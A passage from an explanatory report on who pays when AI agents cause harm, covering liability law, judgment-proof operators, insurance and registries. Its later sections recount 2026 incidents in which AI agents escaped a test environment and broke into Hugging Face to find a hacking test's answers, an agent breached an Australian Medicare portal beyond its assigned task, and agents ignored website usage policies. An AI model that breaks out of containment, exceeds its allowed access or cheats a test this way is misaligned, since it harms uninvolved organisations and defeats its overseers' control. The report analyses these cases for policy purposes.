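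The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for professional purposes, and to professional data. Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own. Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation.

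A family could therefore seek compensation if a defective agent deleted its photographs. The user with an unsuitable television could not recover the $90, and an incorporated retailer could not recover its lost sales. Europe's strictest general liability rule will not cover many of the most likely losses from agents that mainly handle transactions.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims under national law, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. One provision would have introduced a presumption of causation. Under this kind of rule, as Herbosch describes it, a court presumes that the fault caused the harm once the victim has shown both. Unlike the product rules, the proposal could have helped companies and people with purely financial losses where national law already gave them a claim. A retailer's prospects now depend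 heavily on the country, because French law is fairly generous about pure economic loss and German law is not.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. No customer had asked for the attack, and Hugging Face had not agreed to let OpenAI's agents in. KQED reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI was the obvious defendant because it had developed the models and run the test.

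The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community at large. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate controls. As the title suggests, the state seeks court orders and penalties, not damages for Hugging Face.

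The suit does not depend on strict liability. According to the complaint, the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack will depend partly on how many of those incidents came before it and how closely they resembled it.

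The case also shows how hard it can be to prove fault. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigations. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The court had not decided the case as of early December 2026, so these are still allegations. A small retailer would be even less likely than a state to obtain a provider's internal records, which is a good argument for strict liability or a presumption of causation.

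### Harm that no human could have prevented

Arbel and colleagues, who argue for A-corps, object that holding humans liable cannot prevent every harm. If even a careful provider could not have prevented what an agent did, making the provider pay will not enable it to prevent similar harm.

The objection is incomplete because a provider can still decide how many agents to run, which tasks to offer and how much access to give the agents. Suppose that one in every million searches crashes a website, however carefully the provider works. Under strict liability, the provider would have to earn enough from those searches to pay for the outages, or run fewer of them, whereas under negligence it could run as many as it liked once it had taken reasonable care. Even if liability prevented no harm, the retailer would still need the $5,000.

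Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since their findings could become evidence against them. Society currently relies on developers to discover many of these risks. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' safety work before anyone is harmed, and would keep negligence law alongside these checks.

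### Small users and open models

A liability rule that is reasonable for a large provider could ruin a small business. Suppose a florist saves $500 a year by using an agent but faces a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $200,000 claim. The expected cost is $200 a year, so the agent is worthwhile on average, but a single claim could close the shop. A provider with 100,000 similar customers would expect about 100 claims a year and could cover them by charging each customer another $200 a year. This is a reason to put strict liability on the provider. Blycha and colleagues warn that holding deployers strictly liable would discourage the use of agents unless deployers had practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

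Small developers may have the same problem. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage; Weil (2025) responds to him in *The case for AI liability*. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism to a "dramatic halt".

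Weil replies that strict liability would slow AI development substantially only when the expected harm approached the benefits, and that development ought to slow in that case. This reply is less convincing when many of the benefits go to people who do not pay for them. A safer self-driving car, for instance, also protects pedestrians, but its maker cannot charge them. Herbosch suggests that public subsidies or insurance schemes could cover part of the cost in such cases.

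These problems are a reason to avoid a single rule for every AI harm. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) criticises across-the-board strict liability, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose different approaches for different kinds of harm. Strict liability seems well suited to website outages, which providers can often prevent cheaply and retailers cannot easily avoid. It suits disappointing purchases less well, because the user's instructions may have caused them.

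All of these rules are harder to apply to open-weight models, because anyone can download one and run an agent without a provider. Ramakrishnan explains that the developer is no longer vicariously liable once the model has left its control. The model is then like a young person who got job training from a charity and later injures someone while working elsewhere. A developer might still be negligent if it released a model without any safeguards, but the case is much weaker if it included safeguards and somebody else removed them. The new European directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

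Weil thinks courts could plausibly hold a developer liable for harm done with its open-weight model, even if someone had modified it somewhat. But a judgment may be hard to enforce if the developer is abroad and has few assets in the victim's country. The retailer would then have to pursue whoever ran the agent, who might be a student with no savings.

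## Who pays when the agent has no assets

A retailer that wins a $5,000 judgment against a student with no savings may never collect any of it. Lawyers call the student judgment-proof, which means having too few assets to pay the damages a court might award. A company can be judgment-proof too, for example if somebody set it up with $200 so that an agent could trade.

People who can't pay for a loss also have less reason to prevent it. As the economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), someone with $30,000 would lose everything whether the judgment was for $30,000 or $100,000. They may therefore take too little care and accept risky work they would refuse if they had to pay for all the harm.

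### Why a poorly funded company skips the safety check

Suppose a small company's agent updates ordering software for warehouses and earns $10,000 a job. Each job carries a 1% chance of an error that disrupts other businesses and costs them $2 million in total. Paying an engineer $5,000 to check the update first would cut that chance to 0.2%. Assume the company is strictly liable for the whole loss and its owner cares only about average profit.

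Paying the engineer $5,000 to make the check is worthwhile because it lowers the expected damages from $20,000 to $4,000. After both costs, $1,000 of the $10,000 fee is left. Without the check, the job isn't worth doing, because the expected damages exceed the fee by $10,000.

A company with $50,000 faces a different calculation, because $50,000 is the most it can lose. If a precaution costs *c* and lowers the chance of harm by *d*, and the company can lose at most *A*, which is less than the harm, the precaution pays only if:

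*A* × *d* ≥ *c*

Here *d* is 0.008 and *c* is $5,000, so the company needs at least $625,000 before it gains from the check.

| The most the company can lose | Expected payment without the check | Expected payment with the check | Saving from the $5,000 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million (full liability) | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| $625,000 | $6,250 | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| $50,000 | $500 | $100 | $400 |

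The company with $50,000 skips the check and takes the job. Its expected profit is $9,500, while other businesses bear $19,500 in expected losses that nobody will repay. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company that has only $100 million to lose and so builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

In Shavell's own model, care is a continuous quantity *x*, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as care rises. Someone who considers only average cost and can pay for the whole loss *L* chooses the care that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Someone with assets *y* below *L* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, and so takes less care, or none if *y* is low enough.

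The problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would count the engineer's check as reasonable care, paying for it removes the company's 1% chance of liability. The company then gains from the check once it has $500,000, rather than $625,000. A company with $50,000 still doesn't gain from it. When a checked update fails, the victims receive nothing.

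Shavell assumed that care takes effort, not money. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money. Treating the check as a cash expense makes little difference for the warehouse job. In a disaster, the company would have lost that cash anyway, which lowers the threshold under strict liability, but only to $623,750, so negligence still gives the stronger incentive.

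The simple calculation also leaves out the company's future profits. Unlike a company created for a single job, a software firm that expects years of profitable work has more to lose than the money in its account, so it may well pay for the check.

### Splitting one business into twenty

Limited liability lets an owner choose how much to put at risk. Suppose an owner has $1 million and 20 warehouse jobs. A single company with all the money would pay for every check, since each would save it about $8,000 in expected damages. If the owner instead forms 20 companies, each with $50,000 and one job, each check would save only $400 and no company would pay for it.

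The owner can raise expected profit from about $60,000 to $190,000 without lying or hiding any money. The chance of at least one $2 million loss then rises from about 4% to 18%, and the victims of each loss can collect only $50,000 instead of up to $1 million.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that A-corps would multiply in this way, because each would cost money to register and fund. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But the owner in this example would be better off even if each extra company cost $6,000 to set up and run. An agent could also do most of the paperwork. Registration fees alone seem unlikely to stop owners from setting up many A-corps.

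Courts could treat the 20 companies as one business or make the owner pay, which is called veil-piercing, but they have often been reluctant to do either. Arbel and colleagues cite *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). Carlton owned shares in ten taxi companies, each with two cabs and the $10,000 of insurance that the state required as a minimum. After one of the cabs hit a pedestrian, New York's highest court held that thin funding was not enough to make Carlton personally liable. If the required insurance was too low, the court said, the legislature should raise it. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be much more willing to hold the owners of A-corps responsible.

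Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish people who can't pay from people who don't get caught, two problems that earlier writers tended to treat as one. An owner with $2 million whom victims can trace only one time in ten gains just $1,600 from the check, and so skips it. The check would pay for itself only if victims could trace the owner at least 31% of the time. Capital rules would not change this owner's decision, but registration could.

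### Six remedies for a $2 million loss

The remedies in the table differ in how much victims receive and in whether they give anyone a reason to pay for the check. Unless the table says otherwise, the company has $50,000 of its own.

| Remedy | Who sets the amount | Who monitors the agent | Unpaid after the $2 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital of $625,000 | Legislature or regulator | The owner, who could lose the capital | $1.375 million |
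| Surety bond of $575,000 | Statute, registry or customer | The surety, mostly before issuing the bond | At least $1.375 million |
| Compulsory insurance of $2 million | Legislature, within what insurers will sell | The insurer | Nothing, if the policy covers the loss |
| Escrow of the $10,000 fee | The company and its customer | The customer, who checks the finished work | $1.95 million |
| Veil-piercing | A judge, after the loss | Nobody, unless the threat worries the owner | $1 million, if the owner has $1 million in all |
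| Recourse to the owner or provider | Legislature or court | The provider, through its logs and limits | Whatever they cannot pay |

A minimum capital rule would stop the owner from splitting $1 million among 20 companies, since each would need $625,000. But a regulator could easily get the figure wrong, because it depends on the cost and effect of one check. Each company would need only $62,500 if the check cost $500. The Secretary of State would have the same difficulty with AICs under the draft from the Delaware House of Representatives.

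The rule also keeps out companies that would have behaved well. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A firm willing to pay that $100,000 ought to be able to run the plant, but a $2 million asset requirement would exclude the firm if it had less.

Compulsory insurance lets a company with $50,000 take the job safely if the insurer can verify the engineer's check. A $625,000 capital rule would have excluded it. A fair premium for $2 million of cover is $4,000 with the check and $20,000 without it, so the company pays for the check, buys the policy and keeps $1,000. It would not buy the policy voluntarily, because 97.5% of the premium would pay for losses it could not have covered itself.

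If the insurer can't tell whether anyone made the check, it has to charge the same premium either way. A fully insured company then has no reason to pay for the check, so the insurer must expect a 1% failure rate and charge $20,000. At that premium the job loses money, so the company turns it down. This protects other businesses, but it prevents a job that would have been worth doing with the check.

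Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compared requiring capital with requiring insurance. The best insurance requirement does better than the best capital requirement if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Otherwise, capital may do better because insurance weakens the incentive to take care, partly because paying the premium leaves customers with less of their own money to lose. For agents, the choice therefore depends heavily on whether insurers can test and monitor software.

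A surety bond resembles insurance, but the surety expects the company to repay whatever the surety pays out. The surety usually wants collateral or the owner's personal guarantee, which gives the owner a reason to pay to have the agent checked but makes bonds hard to get for people with little money. If the smart contract in the top tier of Werbach's registry held only the deployer's own deposit, no surety would assess the agent first.

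Escrow would have protected the translation agency, but it does little for third parties. The warehouse could hold back the $10,000 fee until the update worked, but the businesses that lost $2 million would have no claim to that money. Holding back the fee also wouldn't change the company's decision, because with $60,000 at stake instead of $50,000, the check would save it only $480.

An owner with $1 million in total might pay for the check for fear that a court would pierce the corporate veil and hold them personally liable. But the check would be worth $5,000 to the owner only if they expected this to happen after at least about 61% of losses, and few owners who had read *Walkovszky* would expect that. Veil-piercing is probably more useful for punishing fraud than for funding compensation.

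Making the owner liable from the start would remove the uncertainty, and an owner with $1 million would pay for the check. A liable provider with at least $2 million would have the full $16,000 incentive to insist on the check, and could refuse to let the agent install an unchecked update. Shavell thinks extending liability this way works well when the other party has assets and can see how much care the company takes. It works less well for a provider that can't see what its customers do, or for an open-weight model that runs without a provider.

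Customers need this protection less than strangers do. Shavell argues that asset and insurance requirements tend to be undesirable when a firm's only victims are its own customers, because customers who know the risks can pay less or go elsewhere. For example, the translation agency could have asked for a $2,000 deposit instead of $400. This argument is weaker for consumers who can't judge an agent's reliability, and it doesn't apply to the businesses that the warehouse update disrupts.

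The government could also require the check. That would be the cheapest solution if regulators knew both the danger and the precaution, but they rarely know both for a new kind of software. Another possibility is to compensate victims without finding a solvent defendant. Some American states require drivers to carry insurance against uninsured motorists, and some have funds for victims whose judgments go unpaid. A levy on providers could pay for a similar fund for people harmed by untraceable or penniless agents. The levy would not give individual owners a reason to be careful unless the fund charged more for riskier agents.

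Shavell suspected in 1986 that a combination of remedies would work best. For agents, escrow seems well suited to debts between buyers and sellers, while provider liability backed by compulsory insurance seems better for harm to strangers. Compulsory insurance requires insurers who are willing to sell the cover.

### What insurers sell

By late 2026 a company could buy insurance for its agents, but only a few sellers offered it. One is Armilla, which arranges policies for underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. In January, it announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation, with broader cover for autonomous agents (Armilla AI, 2026). It describes the limit as an aggregate, so it applies to the total of all claims under the policy.

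The reinsurer Munich Re has sold a different product, aiSure, since 2018. It works like a performance guarantee and pays if a model falls below agreed accuracy levels or produces discriminatory results, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. It mainly protects the business that relies on the model. People harmed by the model would still need someone to claim against.

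Insurers have few past losses from which to calculate premiums. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that merely use AI barely appear. Old records would also soon be out of date, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). That paper proposes that insurers price policies partly on tests of how the agent performs, much as cyber insurers can use the results of staged break-ins.

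The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, already sells insurance on this basis. Its auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the premium depends on how safe the agent proves to be, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company launched. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million in October 2026. It plans to go further by monitoring every agent a company runs, blocking bad actions before they happen and insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

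These methods address the condition in Shavell's model that insurers must be able to observe care. An annual audit could confirm that a company has a rule requiring the engineer's check, while continuous monitoring could confirm that the engineer made the check on a particular job. The $4,000 premium is based on the engineer making that check. Both kinds of insurer have an interest in saying that their tests predict losses, and the market is too young for anyone to know whether they do.

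### What ordinary policies leave out

Many businesses may assume that their existing insurance covers their agents. Insurers call cover "silent" when the policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Trout and colleagues think most of the risk from agents currently falls under such policies, and that insurers have not charged for it. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

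Two insurers could also disagree about which of them should pay. If an agent moves money to the wrong account, the business may blame the developer, and the developer may say the business set the agent up badly. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts such disputes. The victim of the $2 million loss could wait years while the insurers argued.

Other insurers are resolving the uncertainty by excluding AI. Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for American insurers, has produced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's summary of them. The broadest removes a business's general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) when they arise out of generative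 AI. Another removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms.

These exclusions would matter most for an agent that injured someone or damaged property. General liability policies usually don't cover lost sales alone, so the businesses in the warehouse example would depend more on the company's professional liability (errors and omissions) policy. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through those policies too. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers, as saying that many businesses have lost their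 AI cover without replacing it.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed picture of the market in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products, ordinary types of policy and exclusions. They found that some insurers concentrated on declining model performance and others on false output, copyright claims or deepfakes. The study relies mostly on insurers' public statements rather than contracts, and Leung and colleagues treat their count of covered risks as an upper bound, so a business would still have to read its own policy to know what it covers.

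Insurers also generally refuse to cover harm that the customer intended. Delaware's draft law could unintentionally give them a reason to reject claims against AICs, because it presumes that an agent intends foreseeable consequences. If an insurer used that presumption to reject a claim over an agent's false statements, the victim could recover only from the AIC's capital. The legislature could avoid this by stating that the presumption doesn't apply to insurance.

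### Many losses at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 warehouse jobs a year, all with the engineer's check. It expects two $2 million losses and collects $4 million in premiums at the fair price. If a faulty update to one AI model caused 300 of the jobs to fail together, the insurer would owe $600 million.

Many agents could fail at once because so many use the same few models. Three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They consider losses from failures of the underlying model uninsurable and suggest that insurers exclude them for now. That is prudent for the insurers, but a compulsory policy could then cover a single botched update but not the disaster that hurt the most people.

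Trout and colleagues nonetheless think that insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if they shared incident data and agreed on standards. For larger catastrophes, they propose options such as a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, and government backstops. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which delayed construction and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues fear something similar after a major AI accident.

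A law that made insurance compulsory would therefore have to match what insurers were willing to sell. If insurers refused small customers, requiring $2 million of cover for every agent would in effect ban those customers from using agents. A law that accepted any policy with "AI" in its name would let a company comply by buying one that excluded its most likely losses.

### A slave's fund and a ship

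Under Roman law, enslaved people could own nothing. They often managed businesses, but creditors could not enforce debts against them. A master could set aside a fund, called the *peculium*, for a slave to manage. The fund legally belonged to the master, but a creditor who had traded with the slave could sue the master for up to its value, or for more if the master had authorised the deal or profited from it.

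A similar rule for agents would give the translation agency the $200 in the agent's account and probably something for the manual, if the marketing company behind the order had kept it. But a Roman master could first deduct whatever the slave owed the master. Under the same rule, an owner who had "lent" the agent $5,000 could take the full $200, leaving the agency nothing from the account.

The comparison fails partly because software has no stake in the fund comparable to a slave's. Many slaves hoped to buy their freedom with what they saved, so they had their own reasons to protect the fund. The fund was also meant mainly for business debts. If a slave injured someone or damaged their property, the master generally had to pay or hand over the slave, but handing over a copy of an agent would not compensate the victim.

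Maritime law attaches some debts to the ship itself. An unpaid crew can ask a court to seize and sell the ship, even if its owner is abroad. The owner of another vessel that the ship has hit can do the same, despite having no agreement with the ship's owner. The claim usually survives a private sale, so the owner can't defeat it by transferring the ship to a friend. Owners often post security so the ship can keep sailing, which gives the creditor something much like a bond.

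Seizing an agent would work less well than seizing a ship, which is a single valuable object that has to enter a port sooner or later. If a court seized one copy of an agent, another could carry on elsewhere, and nobody would pay much for the seized copy at auction. The court would do better to seize the agent's digital wallet or prepaid computing account, if it could reach the company that held them. Even then, victims could collect only the balance, which for many agents would be far less than the damage they could do.

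## Whether rules that depend on acceptance reach those who never accepted

Insurance, escrow and minimum capital protect people only if somebody arranges them before the loss. A careful company may do this because its customers insist. But customers have little reason to insist on protection for strangers, and some operators will refuse any terms that make them easier to sue.

Terms that bind only those who accept them can fail in three cases. Injured third parties, such as a small retailer whose website crashes, were never offered an agreement. Some operators don't register because they plan to cheat, dislike the cost or don't know that they are running an agent. Some agents act outside anyone's instructions, so their operator's promises may not affect what they do.

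Third parties need a rule that applies without their consent, such as strict liability, and a defendant they can find. Registration could identify the defendant, but only if operators register. Scholars disagree about whether the law has to force operators to do so.

### Incentives or a mandate

Werbach expects legal protection and affordable insurance to draw operators in without a government mandate.

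Arbel and colleagues expect part of this to happen. A company that sells on credit will want to deal with someone it can sue, so it may turn away agents that have no registered company behind them. But Arbel and colleagues would eventually make A-corps compulsory, and they give four reasons why voluntary adoption would fall short.

Their first reason is that people don't choose who injures them. A pedestrian has no chance to check the registration of the AI-driven car that hits them. An agent may also show false credentials or claim to belong to a company it has no connection with. In some deals, such as sales of illegal goods, both sides want secrecy. And many honest businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with, because checking costs money, delays sales and drives away customers, and because a business that never checked may be harder to blame.

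This last reason is probably the most important in ordinary commerce. A shop that has received $600 by card for a television gains little by turning away an unregistered agent, because it loses nothing if the same agent crashes another retailer's website an hour later.

If Werbach is right, the registered share of agents should keep rising without a mandate, and unregistered agents should find it increasingly hard to get work. If Arbel and colleagues are right, registration should become common where businesses give credit or sign long contracts, then level off, and the agents still unregistered would cause more than their share of the harm. Nobody has run a registry of this kind for long enough to show which prediction is correct.

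Even if most operators register, the few who don't could cause most of the losses. Suppose 950 of 1,000 operators register and each causes $100 a year in losses to strangers, while the other 50 cause $10,000 each. The registry would then cover 95% of operators but only about 16% of the losses.

A mandate might not catch those 50 operators either, since someone who ignores the law against fraud will probably ignore a registration law too. A mandate would do more to bring in operators who are indifferent to registering. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have staff using AI agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. A company can't register agents it doesn't know about, and a voluntary scheme gives it little reason to look for them. A fine for each unregistered agent would encourage it to look.

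Under the mandate that Arbel and colleagues propose, operators would have to register their agents and have them present credentials, and businesses would have to verify those credentials, much as banks check their customers' identity. Penalties for a business that failed to check might include shared liability, which could be the most useful part of the mandate for third parties. If a cloud company rented computers to an unregistered agent that then crashed the retailer's website, the retailer might have a solvent defendant even if it never found the operator. A lighter version would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, or to activities such as driving that put strangers at risk.

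An agent could avoid the proposed requirement by passing as a person, because Arbel and colleagues would not require people who buy things for themselves to show anything new. Most agent orders on Forter's network already go through checkout pages designed for people. To prevent this, shops would have to get much better at detecting agents or ask every customer to prove that they are human, which would inconvenience people who have never used an agent.

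### The breach of Hugging Face

In two incidents in 2026, agents harmed organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know who was responsible or which AI model the agents used. It later said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

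On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the hacking test OpenAI was giving them. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* dates the agents' escape from the test environment to between July 11 and 13, so the public learned whose they were eight to ten days after the escape.

OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, whereas ITPro cites Reuters' sources as saying the company knew nothing until Hugging Face published its disclosure. On either account, the public learned who was responsible because OpenAI recognised its own agents and said so. No registry or agent identifier was involved, so an operator who wanted to stay hidden could have kept quiet.

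Terms of service would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI publishes some of its models on Hugging Face, so it had presumably accepted the site's terms as a company. But a clause against breaking in would have added little to the criminal law, and the agents weren't trying to buy or sign anything.

A different kind of agreement could have helped after the incident, such as a promise by OpenAI to notify Hugging Face within 24 hours if a test went wrong and to pay for the investigation. But few companies would think to negotiate such a promise in advance, and it would protect only those that did. OpenAI later reported that its models had also accessed four accounts on four other services during the incident. The owners of those services would each have needed their own agreement, whereas a statute could give all of them the same rights.

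Restrictions on the use of AI hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the material looked like hacking. The attacker, Hugging Face complained, "was bound by no usage policy". The company finished the analysis with an open-weight model on its own computers. Any scheme that puts more checks on those who comply risks the same problem, since some of them will be victims who need to act quickly.

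Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If he is right, a rule that imposed liability only for malice would leave Hugging Face to pay for the clean-up itself.

Other organisations may not know that an agent affected them. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in the state's complaint, Xinhua reports. OpenAI may have informed some of the affected organisations privately, since it says that it notifies organisations when it finds a possible effect on their systems (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). OpenAI's spokesperson objected that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified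 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other labs have identified the same problem, that is a reason for a general duty to notify victims.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The date comes from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline. Early news reports gave the date as July 18.

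The agent retrieved public and non-public files. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the material "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The harm therefore fell mostly on the government, which had to investigate, close the portal and move the data to more secure systems.

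Notice took far longer than in the Hugging Face case:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing old test and training runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
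| September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Nobody at Services Australia knew there was anything to trace until OpenAI sent its email, which said whose model it was. An agent identifier would probably have made little difference here, because identifiers help victims who have already noticed a loss and want to know who caused it. A legal duty to report such incidents within a few days of discovering them could have saved nearly four weeks, because OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12. To save much more time, the law would probably also have needed to require OpenAI to review its test runs sooner.

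A registry with a contact for each organisation might have saved a little more time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called this an unacceptable way to notify the government. But the agency's own procedures accounted for much of the delay after the email arrived.

Terms of use on the portal would have mattered even less than at Hugging Face. Marles said nobody had asked the agent to break in, so it had gone beyond what its operator wanted. Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Such charges would not depend on whether the company or its agent had accepted any terms.

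Both incidents involved a rich, well-known company that eventually came forward. A mandatory registry would almost certainly have listed OpenAI, and the agents could still have done the same things. The incidents therefore provide a good deal of evidence about agents that exceed their instructions but little about operators who hide.

### What agents and crawlers do with posted rules

Transluce, an AI research lab, found weaker but broader evidence in public web archives. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that used aggressive tactics to get public data from the websites of several federal departments and of agencies in five states. The agents sometimes violated "explicit usage policies". Cable and colleagues found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information. Huamani and Burke report that Transluce could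 not clearly attribute some of the activity to OpenAI, so the affected agencies may have had nobody to hold to the terms that agents ignored.

These cases don't show how often agents break rules, because Transluce was looking for misbehaviour and did not count the agents that behaved well. Research on web crawlers gives a better idea of the rate. Many websites have a robots.txt file, in which the owner lists the pages bots may and may not visit. Bots can read it without signing anything, and nothing happens automatically to a bot that disobeys.

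In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, published in 2025, Taein Kim and colleagues at Duke University varied robots.txt files and used the university's web logs to follow 130 bots that identified themselves over 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Bots that hide their identity may well comply less often.

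Robots.txt is a weak comparison for a mandatory registry, because ignoring it usually has no legal consequence. Company ownership reports are a better one. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, most small American companies had to tell the Treasury who really owned them. Filing was free, and fines for not filing could exceed $500 a day. The Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, estimated that about 32.6 million companies would have to report in the first year. By early December 2024, a month before the deadline for most companies, it had received only about 10 million reports.

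Some of the companies that had not filed would no doubt have done so at the last minute, but a court suspended the rule in December 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which were nearly all of those covered. Many owners had probably never heard of the duty to file. Agent registration would have the same serious problem, since a florist who switches on a shopping assistant may not realise that the law treats this as deploying an agent. Providers could register agents automatically when customers switch them on. Compliance would then depend on a few hundred companies instead of millions of users, except for agents that people run without a provider.

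The ownership rule also shows that a mandate can disappear. Werbach's approach has an advantage here, because operators who register to get cheaper insurance would still have that reason after a change of government.

### Banks, cloud companies and app stores

A government that can't reach every operator might regulate the companies that agents depend on. Hadfield and colleagues consider limiting agents' access to payment systems through compliance checks, transaction restrictions and freezes on accounts linked to rogue agents. An operator who had accepted no terms still couldn't pay through a bank that refused its agent.

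Banks are an obvious place to start because they already have to verify their customers' identity. A payment that an agent makes from an ordinary account can therefore be traced to a person, even if nobody has registered the agent. That person may be the wrong one, such as a student who lends their name for $50. The bank may also not know that an agent was involved, because it sees a normal payment from a verified customer. Card networks could tell merchants to refuse unregistered agents, but merchants would also need a way to recognise them.

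Payment controls also don't stop agents that aren't buying anything, such as the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems and the Medicare portal, or an agent that crashes a retailer's website while comparing prices.

Every agent needs a computer to run on, so cloud computing companies could reach some of the agents that never accepted the terms. They could require customers to register their agents and could shut down an agent after a serious complaint. A retailer that could identify only the source of the traffic could then complain to the cloud company. But a cloud company may not be able to tell which programs on a rented computer are agents, and it usually has good reasons not to inspect its customers' work. Smaller models can also run on home computers, which cloud companies don't control.

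This check would have been weak in the two OpenAI incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started in OpenAI's own research environment, so OpenAI would have been checking itself. For such cases, outside inspection of how AI companies contain their tests would be more useful than a rule for cloud customers.

A rule enforced through app stores could reach many consumers through very few companies. Apple and Google could refuse to list any shopping agent whose provider had not registered, and the provider of a popular app would have to comply or lose most of its phone users. But the rule would miss agents used through a web browser and open-weight models that people run themselves. It would mostly affect established providers, which would have been the easiest to persuade anyway.

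These companies would also make mistakes. If a bank wrongly froze the account of the florist's agent, the florist might miss a week of orders with no quick way to appeal. A platform could also use the registration rule as an excuse to exclude a competitor's agent. Any law that enlisted private companies in this way would need a fast appeals procedure. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits might still drive agents towards less regulated financial systems.

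### Cryptocurrency and foreign registries

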